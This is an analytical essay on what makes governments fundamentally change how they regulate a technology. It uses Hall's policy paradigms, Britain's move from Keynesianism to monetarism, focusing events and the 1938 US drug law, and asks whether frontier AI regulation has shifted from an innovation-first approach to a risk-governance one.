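# What makes governments change how they regulate a fast-moving technology, and whether frontier AI has done so

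## What counts as a fundamental shift in regulation

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2025* defines general-purpose systems as those that can do many different tasks, such as writing, coding, translating or generating images. Lawmakers single out the strongest models because they worry about a few severe harms. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, every US state bill on frontier AI covers cyberattacks, serious crimes that a model commits with little human control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

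Since 2023 governments have dealt with these harms in different ways, and some have changed course. It is hard to say whether any has made a fundamental change, because governments adjust their rules all the time, for example by moving a deadline, renaming an office or turning a guideline into a law. Political scientists have spent decades trying to distinguish such adjustments from the rare occasions when a government starts to pursue different goals.

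The most capable models change over time, so legislators need a measure that companies can check. Most use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into making a model. California's frontier AI law, S.B. 53, covers models above 10²⁶ operations if the developer also earned at least $500 million in the previous year. The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on models from 10²⁵ operations upwards, and the European AI Office can add smaller ones by name. Epoch AI estimates cited by CSIS suggest that only three models were above California's threshold in May 2026, and about fifteen more were between the two thresholds. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026 and the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instead has the director of the National Security Agency use classified tests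 of cyber capability to decide which models count as a "covered frontier model".

### Two regimes

A regulatory regime is more than a statute. *Where risk society meets the regulatory state* (Hood, Rothstein and colleagues, 1999) treats it as a bundle of "director", "detector" and "effector" activities. *Brief book review* (2019), a review of a later book by three of the same scholars, describes these as setting standards, gathering information and changing people's behaviour. A country can write strict standards and give nobody the job of checking whether they are met.

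The main goal of an innovation-first regime is fast development. Its best-known defender is Adam Thierer, an American technology-policy analyst, who calls the idea permissionless innovation. *does permissionless innovation even mean anything* (2017) defines this as permitting experiments with new technologies by default, letting them continue unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will seriously harm society, and dealing with any problems later. The burden of proof falls on whoever wants a restriction. Thierer's preferred tools, in the Mercatus Center's *Permissionless Innovation*, include education, social pressure, voluntary self-regulation and targeted enforcement of existing law, especially the common law. These tools don't require a new regulator, since courts and existing agencies can act after the harm. A government can still test models or publish standards under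 such a regime, as long as companies may decline to take part.

According to a May 2026 article in Lawfare, the Trump administration and other "accelerationists" held that government should intervene little until evidence shows that existing law cannot steer AI towards the country's economic and security goals. This version of the innovation-first position therefore includes a condition for its own revision, but a loose one, because people can disagree for a long time about whether the evidence is sufficient.

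A risk-governance regime has a different leading goal, which is to find and limit serious harm before it happens. The idea is older than AI. In the United States, people whom industry had harmed used to depend largely on tort law, the law of suing for damages, and they had to prove their case. That worked badly for harms that were indirect or slow to appear. Between the 1960s and the 1990s the federal government moved towards regulating health, safety and environmental harms that it anticipated, and other countries followed, as van der Heijden (2019), in *Risk governance and risk-based regulation*, recounts in a review of the academic literature. (Risk-based regulation, despite the name, is something narrower: a way for an agency to spend its limited staff and money on the highest risks first. An agency in an innovation-first country can do that too.)

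In all nine of the frontier AI frameworks that CSIS compares, the developer writes a safety framework, publishes it, assesses the model's dangerous capabilities and takes steps to reduce the risk. But the nine include a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed in Seoul in 2024 and a proposal from the AI company Anthropic, so these four measures do not distinguish voluntary from binding regimes. The difference is whether the law requires the developer to take the measures and whether a body exists that can enforce that duty, as the European AI Office does for the EU.

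Risk governance shifts some of the burden of proof to the developer, but seldom all of it. Even in the EU, whose treaty contains the precautionary principle (the rule that authorities may act against a possible danger before the science is settled), consumers and their associations usually have to show that a product is dangerous. According to *The precautionary principle*, EUR-Lex's summary of the European Commission's guidance, the exceptions are medicines, pesticides and food additives, and for other products authorities may ask the producer to prove the absence of danger case by case. Frontier AI laws also shift only part of the burden. A developer has to look for dangers and account for what it does about them, but unlike a drug company, it does not have to convince a regulator that its product is safe before selling it.

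Governments mix these elements. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), Thierer acknowledges that many hybrids lie between the poles, but regards the crucial choice as whether the starting default is closer to a green light or a red one. One country can also hold different positions at different levels of government, so a verdict on "the United States" has to specify which level it covers. In *A question of style?* (2026), Harcourt, Radaelli and Trein contrast the EU's comprehensive framework with a piecemeal and voluntary US federal approach, and discuss the American states separately.

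### Policy paradigms and three orders of change

The standard vocabulary for degrees of change comes from *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State* (Hall, 1993), a study of how Britain moved from Keynesian to monetarist economic policy. Peter Hall, a political scientist, observes that officials work within a framework of ideas about what the problem is, which goals matter and which tools suit. He calls this a policy paradigm, borrowing from Thomas Kuhn's account of how scientists work within shared assumptions until a new set replaces them. Officials take much of a paradigm for granted and find it hard to question because it is built into the terms they use to discuss their work.

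Within a paradigm, Hall separates the goal of a policy, the instrument that serves it and the setting of the instrument, and takes old-age support as the example. The goal is to relieve the financial problems of the elderly, the instrument is an old-age pension, and the setting is the level of benefits. The reforms that follow are invented to fit those parts:

- A government raises the benefit by 3 per cent. Only the setting has moved, and this is first-order change.
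- It replaces the state pension with subsidies for private saving, still in order to support people in old age. The instrument has changed along with its settings, which makes this second-order change.
- It decides that the real problem is what pensions cost the taxpayer, puts holding down that cost first, and rebuilds the whole scheme to suit. Goal, instrument and settings have changed together, and Hall calls this third-order change.

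The same categories apply to AI rules. A legislature makes a first-order change when it raises a compute threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations or shortens the deadline for reporting an incident from 15 days to 72 hours. It makes a second-order change when it replaces developers' self-assessments with mandatory outside audits. A government that had put speed first would make a third-order change if it began to put preventing serious harm first and changed its tools and their settings accordingly.

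Many small changes need not add up to a large one. Hall finds that in the British record, first- and second-order changes "did not cumulate into third order change". This is because small changes take the existing goal for granted. Officials who raise the benefit are deciding how best to support the elderly, and they can keep doing so for fifty years without asking whether that is the right question. Some adjustments even protect the existing goal. For example, a government may set up a voluntary testing scheme because it hopes to avoid a binding one. However, *New pathways to paradigm change in public policy* (Sewerin, Cashore and Howlett, 2022) describes a route by which low-level changes build upwards, provided they work well enough that the people they affect press for more.

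Sewerin and colleagues say the field lacks broadly accepted definitions even of words like "major" and "incremental". They count a change as paradigmatic when it transforms a policy's high-level goals and its "instrumental logic", meaning the general idea of how the state gets people to act. To apply this rule, they use a scheme that splits each of Hall's three levels into an aim and a means, which gives six parts. For the pension, the aims, from the highest level to the lowest, might be to relieve hardship in old age, to keep every pensioner above some income line, and to set that line at an exact position. The matching means would be the idea that the state pays people directly, the pension itself, and the weekly amount.

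The finer scheme captures a change that Hall's can miss, in which an instrument keeps its name but its logic changes. Government testing of AI models could change in this way. It can be a service that developers may use or a condition they must meet before release, and officials might call it "pre-deployment evaluation" in both cases.

*The Politics of Policy Anomalies* (Wilder and Howlett, 2013) reports that Oliver and Pemberton, who re-examined Hall's British case in 2004, found changes much larger than second-order that still fell short of a paradigm shift because officials adopted some of the new ideas and rejected others. They also found that third-order change had come from inside government at least three times since 1930, whereas Hall expects it to come with a shift in who holds authority.

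Hall writes that full paradigms are most likely in technical fields with a body of specialised knowledge, and that they have most force where experts or long-serving officials run policy. In other fields, he says, the ideas are looser and more varied, and sometimes little more than a metaphor, such as the "war on drugs". Frontier AI is technical, but its regulation is only a few years old, and "winning the race" may describe some governments' thinking better than any worked-out theory. If so, sudden swings in AI policy would be less surprising, and each would be weaker evidence of a paradigm shift.

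### Five questions

Hall's scheme and the corrections to it yield five questions to put to a government's record.

1. **Have officials redefined the problem?** On the innovation-first view the trouble is whatever slows development down, such as burdensome rules. On the risk-governance view the trouble is what a model could do. A paradigm also guides what officials observe, so a real redefinition should show in what they begin to measure, as well as in what they say.
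2. **Has the ranking of goals changed?** Nearly every government wants both innovation and safety, and statements of purpose usually list both. The ranking shows when the two collide, for instance when a company wants to release a model and the testers want another month.
3. **Have the tools changed?** Moving from voluntary agreements to binding duties, audits, licences or a power to stop a release would count.
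4. **Have their settings changed?** These are the thresholds, deadlines and fines, and the list of models that the rules cover.
5. **Has authority moved to a different body?** Hall's term is the locus of authority: the people or bodies whose judgement decides policy. For AI the candidates include the developers themselves, a technical agency, the security services and the courts.

If only the fourth answer is yes, the change is first-order. If the third and fourth are yes and the goals keep their old ranking, it is second-order. Third-order change requires a yes to each of the first four questions, and the new tools must serve the new ranking of goals. The fifth answer is supporting evidence. Hall saw a shift of authority as critical to paradigm change, but Oliver and Pemberton's work suggests that officials can change paradigms without one, so a no does not rule out third-order change. A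 yes does not establish it either, because a government can move responsibility from one agency to another without changing its goals.

Around 2000, British energy policy centred on keeping markets competitive and freely trading. Kern, Kuzemko and Mitchell (2014), in *Measuring and explaining policy paradigm change*, examined the years from 2000 to 2011 and concluded that the paradigm had changed. Kuzemko's summary of the paper cites a new objective (limiting climate change), a new Department of Energy and Climate Change, and new policies to redesign the market and support renewable energy. But fear of losing energy supplies had driven the reforms as much as climate change had, and the government was subsidising low-carbon power while also backing more fossil fuel extraction. A handful of established companies still dominated the system. The policy shift would also count as a third-order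 change under the five questions, but they cover policy, so changes in the industry need separate evidence.

A change in rhetoric alone is weak evidence of a fundamental shift in regulation. Edward Heath's Conservative government won office in Britain in 1970 on promises to cut taxes and shrink the state's economic role, but it reversed course when unemployment rose. Hall argues that it did so because it had no alternative economic theory to fall back on. Rhetoric can also change while the rules stay the same. By 2026, CSIS observes, "safety" had dropped out of the names of the international AI summits and of the British and American testing institutes, but it remained at the core of the American state bills.

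A single executive order is also weak evidence of a fundamental shift because a president can revoke it with a signature. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, in October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it less than fifteen months later, on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). An order also has to work within existing law and budgets. On Hall's account, a contest between paradigms ends only when supporters of the new one hold positions of authority and have rebuilt the organisation and its routines around it. That takes staff and procedures, and in the United States probably a statute.

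Even if everyone agreed on these terms, scholars would still disagree about what causes a third-order change. Some point to accumulated failures, others to a sudden crisis, and others to shifts of attention and small steps that build on each other. AI policy analysts also disagree about whether one has happened. Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary review of the strongest models before release. The Congressional Research Service judges that the order "broadly appears to continue" the existing federal approach. Liu (2026), writing for the Federation of American Scientists, sees the same review as "an important shift".

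## The view that accumulated anomalies cause the shift

Hall's explanation of paradigm change starts with events that officials cannot make sense of. He was arguing against theorists who held that experts in and around government do most of the learning behind policy, and that voters, parties and the press matter little. They had extended an idea from the political scientist Hugh Heclo, who wrote in 1974 that governments "puzzle" as well as exercise power, meaning that they look at what the last policy did and adjust the next one. Britain should have fit the stronger claim well, since its civil service was closed and hierarchical and economic policy is technical. Hall found that the claim held for small changes in British policy but not for the paradigm change.

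### From science to policy

In Kuhn's account, scientists usually set aside a result that does not fit their theory, or adjust the theory to cover it. They look seriously for another theory only when such results accumulate.

Hall applies this idea to government, where an anomaly is a development that officials can neither predict nor explain with the ideas they have. A recession in 1960 would have been bad news but not an anomaly, because a Keynesian official could say what had caused it and what to do about it.

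Policymakers first try to stretch the existing paradigm to cover an anomaly, using exceptions and special measures. This keeps policy going, but each exception makes the framework a little less coherent. They also experiment with new tools. If the paradigm can't deal with the problem, these experiments fail too and damage the credibility of its advocates. Ministers then hear conflicting advice and have to decide whom to believe, so authority starts to shift. Outsiders join the argument, followed by the political parties, until supporters of one paradigm control the posts and the procedures.

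Hall thinks politics has to decide the matter because the evidence can't do so alone. Each paradigm comes with its own account of how the world works, and its supporters choose and read their data accordingly. Kuhn's word for this is incommensurability. Faced with the same rise in unemployment, a Keynesian of the 1970s would conclude that people were spending too little and that the government should spend more. A monetarist would blame trade unions and the labour market, and would expect extra spending to push up prices without creating lasting jobs.

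### Britain from 1970 to 1982

For about thirty years after the Second World War, the Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, ran the economy on broadly Keynesian lines. Its economists regarded the private economy as unstable and used taxes and public spending to steady it. The government had promised high and stable employment in a 1944 white paper. Officials also relied on the Phillips curve, a pattern in past data in which inflation and unemployment moved in opposite directions.

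Unemployment had not gone above 2.5 per cent since the war. It rose from that level at the end of 1970 to 3.8 per cent by early 1972, according to Oliver and Pemberton's *Learning and Change in Twentieth-Century British Economic Policy*, which retests Hall's case over seventy years. Edward Heath's Conservative government responded in the usual Keynesian way, with higher spending and lower taxes. Policymakers believed that people's expectations of inflation would not change, so they did not expect inflation and unemployment to rise together. Both rose, and a fourfold increase in the price of oil in 1973 and 1974 then drove them higher.

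The Treasury made a series of mistakes. In 1973 the government relied on inflation forecasts that were much too low, and it signed cost-of-living agreements that added to inflation. In March 1974 the Treasury backed higher taxes on companies, and by the autumn it had to give them emergency relief. Public spending in 1974–75 was £4.9 billion higher than the published plans and announced changes could account for.

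Governments of both parties tried to patch the framework with incomes policies, which limited how fast wages could rise. Hall sees these as especially damaging. Keynesian management had appealed partly because a government could steer the economy as a whole without telling any particular firm or worker what to do, but ministers were now negotiating pay with unions. Heath's incomes policy broke down when the miners took industrial action for a larger pay rise than it allowed. The government put industry on a three-day week, called an election and lost.

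The Labour government that followed did no better. In the spring of 1976 it tried to lower the pound slightly and set off a run on the currency. It had to go to the International Monetary Fund for help and make severe spending cuts. James Callaghan, the prime minister, told that year's Labour conference that governments could no longer spend their way out of a recession.

Labour also adopted targets for the growth of the money supply, and some analysts date British monetarism from then. Hall disagrees, because Labour ministers still held themselves responsible for unemployment and still believed in incomes policies. In his view, they had added a monetarist tool to a Keynesian framework. Oliver and Pemberton report that the chancellor, Denis Healey, later acknowledged that he had introduced the targets for political purposes.

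By this time the Treasury was losing its near-monopoly on economic advice. In 1976 distrustful members of parliament made the government release details of its secret economic model, and in 1977 Callaghan overruled the Treasury in favour of the Bank of England on several important questions. The debate that had gone on inside the Treasury also became public. The model's release encouraged people to set up new research institutes, City firms enlarged their economics departments, and newspapers printed more, and more sophisticated, economic commentary.

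Few British economists were monetarists. Hall writes that the great majority of the government's economists were "virtually as Keynesian in 1979 as they had been in 1970". The pressure for monetarism came from journalists such as William Rees-Mogg and Samuel Brittan and politicians such as Margaret Thatcher and Keith Joseph. They favored it partly because it was the most fully developed alternative and had substantial support among American economists. The main rival, from a group of economists at Cambridge, had lost credibility when some of its central predictions failed in 1975 and 1976. Monetarism also gave Conservatives new arguments for things they already wanted, such as a smaller state and weaker unions, and it was simple to explain. If the government held the money supply to a strict target, unions would have to lower their wage demands or see their members lose their jobs.

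Officials did lead other changes in the same years. They designed a new system of credit control in 1971 and a new way of capping departmental budgets in 1976, and in the early 1980s they persuaded ministers to give up rigid money targets. Hall classes all three as changes of instrument. Experts inside government produced new instruments, but the new ranking of goals came from a public fight that most of them lost. This contrast is the best evidence for Hall's account, because both kinds of change happened in the same country and field within a short period. The case is hard to reconcile with the view that a government reorders its goals once expert opinion has changed.

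The Conservatives won the election of May 1979. Hall thinks the collapse of incomes policy the previous winter probably helped them more than any enthusiasm for monetarism, so the new paradigm came in because voters rejected a government that had failed. Thatcher then filled the cabinet's economic committees with people who agreed with her, brought in an outside monetarist as the Treasury's chief economic adviser, and over time promoted sympathetic or pliable civil servants. By 1982, in Hall's judgement, the working routines of the Treasury and the Bank had moved decisively towards monetarism. Fighting inflation had replaced fighting unemployment as the first aim of policy.

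### Why a worked-out alternative matters

Heath and Thatcher both faced rising unemployment and heavy pressure from business and unions to stimulate the economy, but only Heath gave way and retreated from his promises of 1970. Hall allows that Thatcher had learned from Heath's experience, but puts more weight on the economic theory each had available. Heath had only Keynesian theory, which called for more spending. Thatcher could answer the same demands with a theory in which more spending would make matters worse.

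Two governments are a small sample, and they differed in other ways. By 1979, for instance, a decade of pay negotiations had made the unions much less popular. But in a footnote, Hall also compares two periods under the same prime minister. Thatcher refused to stimulate the economy in 1980–81 but accepted a stimulus in 1986–87, by which time monetarism had lost much of its coherence and credibility.

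In *Brother, Can You Paradigm?* (2013), Hall generalised the point, arguing that a major shift needs a motivation, a means and a motor. After 1945 the motivation was the depression, fascism and war of the previous fifteen years, the means was Keynes's theory, and the motor was competition between parties for working-class votes. In the 1980s the motivation was the economic failure of the 1970s and the means was monetarism. The motor at first was the authorities' desperation about inflation, together with the ambitions of politicians like Thatcher and Ronald Reagan.

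Failure therefore supplies only one of the three. A government that loses faith in its approach and has no developed alternative will probably do what Heath did. For AI, risk governance is an alternative, but it is not obvious that anyone has developed it for frontier models as fully as economists had developed monetarism by 1979.

### Evidence or persuasion

Hall's concept has many admirers. Baumgartner (2014), in *Ideas, paradigms and confusions*, agrees that it has had an enormous and positive effect on the study of public policy. The most searching criticism comes from Blyth (2013), who argues in *Paradigms and Paradox* that Hall uses two different logics to explain how governments learn, and that they can't both be true.

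Blyth calls one logic "Bayesian", after the rule for updating a belief as evidence comes in. Policy errors add up as a government gets bad results and changes its settings, gets more bad results and changes its instruments, and finally gives up its goals. The facts cause the change, and anyone who looked at them fairly would move in the same direction. Blyth calls the other logic "constructivist". On this view, facts need interpreting before they can count for or against anything, and a community's truths are the conventions its members share. A shift therefore depends on who persuades whom that a failure has taken place, and on what they say has failed.

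emptywheel's *Paradigm Change Through Authority and Arguments about Truth*, a blog post that quotes Blyth's article at length, gives Blyth's view of the British case. Blyth denies that the 1970s were a natural test of Keynesian economics. Within Keynesian terms its failure was not established, but the monetarists took control of the story and got the country's poor performance accepted as proof.

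A reasonable defense of Hall is that the two logics apply to different stages. Events strain a paradigm, and politics decides what replaces it. Hall says that experts can rarely choose between paradigms on scientific grounds alone, so he can hardly have thought that evidence alone settled the choice of monetarism. But this defense doesn't fully answer Blyth, whose objection also applies to the first stage. If people have to be persuaded that something is an anomaly, persuasion matters from the beginning. The 1970s suggest a middle position. The Treasury's forecasts were wrong by its own measures, and a Labour prime minister admitted that the old remedy had stopped working, so people who weren't monetarists could see that something had gone wrong. Monetarists were needed to make the case that Keynesian theory as a whole was to blame.

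Blyth's other argument is about the financial crisis of 2008. Since the 1980s, most rich countries had followed what scholars usually call neoliberalism, in which markets drive growth and governments put stable prices ahead of full employment. If accumulated failure brings down paradigms, the crisis should have brought this one down. The banks nearly collapsed, but no third-order change in economic policy followed.

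*Of Paradigms and Power* (Carstensen and Matthijs, 2018) describes how Gordon Brown's Labour government in Britain announced a bank rescue worth 28 per cent of GDP, launched a large stimulus, and raised income tax on the highest earners from 40 to 50 per cent, while the Bank of England cut interest rates to the lowest level in its history. For a few months these measures looked as if they might bring about a paradigm shift. Hodson and Mabbett (2009) applied Hall's scheme to them almost at once and concluded that Britain had not yet fundamentally reordered the aims, instruments and institutions of its economic policy.

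They were right to be cautious. Carstensen and Matthijs find that Brown used Keynesian tools to rescue the existing model. Britain's public debt rose from 43.7 per cent of GDP in 2007 to 78.4 per cent in 2010, and the Conservatives campaigned that year on a story of irresponsible spending and a debt crisis. The Conservatives won that argument, and the next government cut spending. Much the same happened internationally. In Truthout's *Paradigms Lost*, Blyth recalls that by the time the G20 met in Paris, governments were arguing only over how much austerity to have.

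Blyth, as summarised by emptywheel, gives several reasons why the old ideas survived. New systems take time to work out, and a paradigm can fail before a replacement is ready. Economics professors have tenure and reputations to protect, and staff at bodies like the IMF and the World Bank have similar reasons to resist change. Supporters of the old view held so many positions across institutions that the few prominent dissenters had to spread their attacks too thin. Blyth concludes that "the sociological can trump the scientific", because those in authority kept it even after the facts had gone against them.

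Hall wrote in the 2013 commentary that nobody should be surprised, since "such processes take time". Voters' anger about inequality and stagnant incomes provided some motivation for change. But a new paradigm on that scale would have to address the political problems of its own age, including a loss of faith in the state, which a plain return to Keynes would not do. Politicians as well as economists would have to build it, with plenty of false starts.

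That was reasonable in 2013, but it gets weaker with the years, because if every delay counts as "not yet", no case could ever go against the theory. Five years later Carstensen and Matthijs still described neoliberalism as bruised and largely intact. A better defence is that Hall never claimed that failure was enough. His sequence also requires a loss of authority and a developed rival, and on Blyth's own evidence both were missing after 2008. On this reading, the crisis doesn't refute Hall's conditions for a paradigm shift, but it does show that the people responsible for a very large failure don't reliably lose their authority. This is a serious concession, because that loss of authority connects the anomalies to the rest of the sequence. In Hall's account, accumulated failure looks close to a necessary condition for change, but a poor predictor of when change will come.

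### Who decides what counts as an anomaly

Wilder and Howlett take up Blyth's question by looking at what policymakers do when results disappoint them. In their view, anomalies are open to interpretation, so officials, ministers and advocates compete to define what has gone wrong, and the prevailing definition largely determines how much policy changes. Wilder and Howlett distinguish anomalies in a policy's settings, its instruments, its specific objectives and its broad goals. A bank failure could be classed as any of these. Perhaps the bank held too little capital, regulators should have used a different tool, they should have watched the whole system rather than single banks, or the country should never have wanted such a large financial sector.

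Wilder and Howlett also doubt that policymakers think in complete paradigms. They borrow the anthropologists' word "bricolage", which means making something from whatever is to hand. Policymakers patch ideas together because they need an answer that is available and politically acceptable, and they tolerate contradictions that a theorist would not accept. Some act as gatekeepers. A senior official or minister with a secure position can reinterpret an awkward observation to fit the preferred scheme, or let it through as a reason for change. Carstensen and Matthijs add that being able not to listen is a form of power. In their example, gatekeepers could present the discovery that some banks were "too big to fail" as a problem to be handled within the existing paradigm, through better rules on systemic risk.

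Hall's account would be circular if anomalies were only what powerful people chose to call anomalies, since any shift could be explained afterwards by saying that somebody had recognised one. Comparing events with what the paradigm's own supporters had predicted beforehand avoids this problem. Treasury economists in the early 1970s, for example, made numerical forecasts that failed. Gatekeepers can still explain away a failed forecast, but an outsider can see that they are doing it.

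The test is harder to apply when a policy's supporters have made no forecasts, and in AI policy their forecasts have mostly been looser. An innovation-first approach deals with harms after they occur, so its defenders expect some incidents that courts later put right. An incident would be an anomaly for them only if existing law and voluntary measures plainly could not handle it, so the AI incidents of 2026 would not count just because they were alarming.

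### Whether paradigms are as separate as Hall supposed

Another objection concerns incommensurability. If two paradigms have no common ground, a government must hold one or the other, and a switch has to be more or less wholesale. Oliver and Pemberton find a good deal of mixing. In the late 1930s the Treasury adopted several of Keynes's instruments, such as active management of demand, while still committed to balanced budgets. They also doubt that monetarism ever took hold as Hall describes, and find little sign that the Bank of England or the Treasury was ever seriously converted. The Thatcher government wanted to control the money supply directly, through the quantity of cash and bank reserves, but the Bank talked it out of the idea. By the later 1980s ministers had dropped the money targets and kept a broader set of market-friendly ideas that could no longer accurately be called "monetarist".

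Later governments kept adjusting the mixture. Under Tony Blair and Gordon Brown, public spending on health rose from 5.4 per cent of GDP in 2000 to 8 per cent in 2009, which a strict Thatcherite would not have accepted. Carstensen and Matthijs place changes like this between Hall's second and third orders, because governments altered secondary goals, such as what kind of society growth should pay for, but kept price stability as their main goal.

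The first goal did not change through four prime ministers and a financial crisis, although nearly everything beneath it did. This supports Hall more than his critics allow. Governments do mix rules of different kinds, so a paradigm can shift without all of a government's rules changing to match. But goals can conflict even when tools do not, and one goal then has to take priority. Hall's claim about incommensurability therefore looks too strong as a description of ideas but fairly sound as a description of priorities.

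The 1960s are stronger evidence against the idea that accumulated anomalies lead to a shift. During the 1950s British officials had noticed inflation, swings between booms and squeezes, and evidence that the country was falling behind its competitors. Journalists, think tanks and economists offered new ideas, and both main parties took them up. In 1962 the government adopted a target of 4 per cent growth a year and new instruments to reach it, including a national council for economic planning and a first attempt at a lasting incomes policy. Britain had anomalies, a search for alternatives and a government willing to act, and the goals of policy had changed.

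It did not last. Other ministries were slow to cooperate, unions kept wages largely out of the planning, and employers and craft unions protected their existing arrangements for training workers. When the pound came under pressure in 1966, the government dropped both the growth target and the planning, though some of the new instruments survived inside the old Keynesian framework. Oliver and Pemberton attribute the failure to the lack of an emergency large enough to make these groups give way. They contrast this with the 1940s, when the Treasury had resisted Keynes's central ideas for years but was using them to write the budget within eighteen months of the outbreak of war.

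## The view that crises cause the shift

Oliver and Pemberton blamed the failure of British planning in the 1960s on the lack of an emergency. Many people who study regulation go further and treat emergencies as the main cause of change. They think governments often know about a danger, and have heard the case for dealing with it, for years, but act only after people die in a way that everyone can see.

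American drug law seems to fit this view well. In 1901 a contaminated diphtheria antitoxin killed thirteen children in St Louis, and in 1902 Congress passed its first law on such products. In 1937 a liquid medicine killed about a hundred people, and in 1938 Congress passed the law that still underlies US drug regulation. In 1962, after thousands of babies abroad were born with missing or shortened limbs, Congress tightened that law. The FDA's history page, *The 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, notes that 1938 was neither the first nor the last time a health bill reached a president only after a therapeutic disaster.

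There are good reasons why a disaster might lead governments to regulate when argument has not. A safety rule brings a small benefit to everybody and a large cost to a few firms, which know what they stand to lose. Before a disaster, most of the people who argue about the rule therefore oppose it. A disaster creates identifiable victims and makes opposing the rule embarrassing. It also ends some factual disputes, because the danger is no longer hypothetical.

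Baumgartner and Chaqués Bonafont (2025), in *Policymaking in times of crisis*, point out that political leaders ignore most issues most of the time because they have too many to handle. They leave these issues to lower-level officials, who follow routine and may lack the authority to make important decisions. A danger can stay with those officials for decades unless something brings it to leaders' attention.

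### Focusing events

The political scientist Thomas Birkland gave the idea its most careful form in *After Disaster* (1997). Birkland defines a focusing event as sudden and fairly rare. People can reasonably see it as harmful, or as a sign that worse harm may come. The harm falls on a particular place or community, and the public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time.

Officials and companies usually learn about a problem before anyone else, which gives them time to describe it in their own terms or keep it quiet. When an oil tanker hits a reef, the public finds out at about the same time. Officials and companies lose their advantage for a while, and critics who normally struggle to get a hearing have an audience that is already listening.

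The definition excludes serious harms that happen gradually. Smoking kills far more people than earthquakes do, but its deaths are spread over time. Birkland calls the events that fit the definition "potential" focusing events because they have features that can change the agenda, but whether they do depends on how people interpret them.

Birkland compared four kinds of event in the United States, using news coverage and testimony to Congress. Hurricanes were frequent and did enormous damage, but hardly any organised group pushed for policies to prevent the losses, so Congress mostly discussed relief. A small professional community of seismologists and engineers used each large earthquake to press for research and better building, and Congress set up a national programme in 1977. Environmental groups pressed for action on oil spills. Congress had argued about oil-spill liability for some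 fourteen years when the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and the Oil Pollution Act became law in August 1990. The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania in 1979, happened when organised groups on both sides were already fighting over nuclear power, and it led to no comparable statute.

The size of a disaster is a poor guide to the size of the response. An event changes policy little unless people are ready to use it to push for change. This claim is more modest than "crises cause change", and more believable. Birkland's evidence is limited because it comes from one country and is better at showing what Congress paid attention to than whether the rules that followed had different goals.

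### The elixir deaths and the 1938 Act

Under the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, a company could sell a new medicine without testing it or asking permission. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) policed labels and impurities after medicines were on sale.

In the autumn of 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a valuable new drug against infections. The firm dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The fullest account of what happened in Washington is by a law professor who had helped to draft the reform bill, David Cavers, in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. Cavers reports that the company's pharmacist checked the mixture only for appearance, flavor and fragrance, and that animal tests or a look at the published literature would have revealed the danger. Patients took "Elixir Sulfanilamide"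 for anything from gonorrhea to a sore throat, and 71 adults and 34 children died, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. (Cavers, writing a year after the deaths, could say only that there were at least 73 and perhaps more than 90.)

Massengill told its salesmen, druggists and doctors to send the product back, but it did not tell them that the drug could kill. The FDA made the company send a second, stronger telegram and assigned nearly all of its field force of 239 inspectors and chemists to the search. They recovered nearly all the remaining stock. The FDA could legally seize the drug because its label was false: an "elixir" is supposed to contain alcohol, and this one had none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no power to seize it.

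Congress already had a reform bill in front of it. Rexford Tugwell, an assistant secretary of agriculture, had started the effort in early 1933 with the president's approval. Walter Campbell, who ran the FDA, and a few colleagues supplied most of the bill's content, and Senator Royal Copeland of New York introduced it that June. The FDA could not legally spend money on lobbying, so it put together an exhibition, which a columnist named the "Chamber of Horrors". According to the Milbank Memorial Fund, one display paired diabetics' letters thanking the makers of Banbar, a useless remedy, with the same patients' death certificates.

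The bill then spent years being rewritten. Most of the witnesses at its first hearings, in December 1933, spoke for industry. Publishers feared losing advertising income, and most newspapers barely mentioned the bill. The Senate passed a version in 1935 after voting 44 to 29 to limit the FDA's power to seize mislabelled goods in many places at once. In 1936 the House rejected the bill by 190 votes to 70 in a dispute over whether the FDA or the Federal Trade Commission should police advertising. The Senate passed it again in March 1937, but the House did not act on it for the rest of the year.

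The bill was still stalled when the deaths began, and it became law on 25 June 1938. According to *Part II*, another page of the FDA's history, it had languished for five years until the disaster, when Congress enhanced and passed it.

The word "enhanced" matters because the 1933 draft had no system for approving drugs before sale. Tugwell's group had instructions to stay within the old administrative framework, and Cavers doubted that a more ambitious bill could have passed or that the science was ready for a general licensing system. He thought it quite possible that the elixir would have reached patients even if Congress had enacted one of the earlier bills. Those bills would have given the FDA better grounds for seizing the drug, but they would not have stopped Massengill from selling it.

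After the deaths, Copeland introduced a separate short bill. It barred any drug that experts did not generally recognise as safe unless the secretary of agriculture had first found that it was not unsafe. Representative Virgil Chapman offered a fuller version, which went into the main bill. The Senate, which had spent five years fighting over seizures and apple sprays, passed Copeland's bill without debate.

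The disaster seems to have helped pass the parts of the law that officials had already drafted, but it caused the part that changed the regime, the clearance of new drugs. Cosmetics, food standards, medical devices and factory inspection were all in the bill before anyone died. Cavers writes that there was seldom reason to doubt that some new law would pass, and that the fight was over how weak it would be. Junod (2018), in *Commemorating the 80th anniversary*, finds it hard to say when Congress would have acted otherwise, though a drug crisis did push the law through. The clearance of new drugs moved the FDA's work on drugs from catching offenders to preventing harm, as Wax (1995) also concludes in *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*. In the terms set out earlier, this is close to a third-order change for new drugs, because the goal, the tool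 and the burden of proof all changed.

The disaster settled the question that its hundred deaths plainly raised, but it did very little for the rest of the bill, where well-organised industries kept winning. In March 1938, months after the deaths, Congress put the Federal Trade Commission in charge of policing drug advertising, as the makers of patent medicines had wanted. On 1 June the House passed a version that let any federal district court hold up a regulation, largely to please apple growers who disliked limits on lead and arsenic residues. The agriculture secretary said it would be better to keep the 1906 law than pass this one. A conference committee then softened the court provision.

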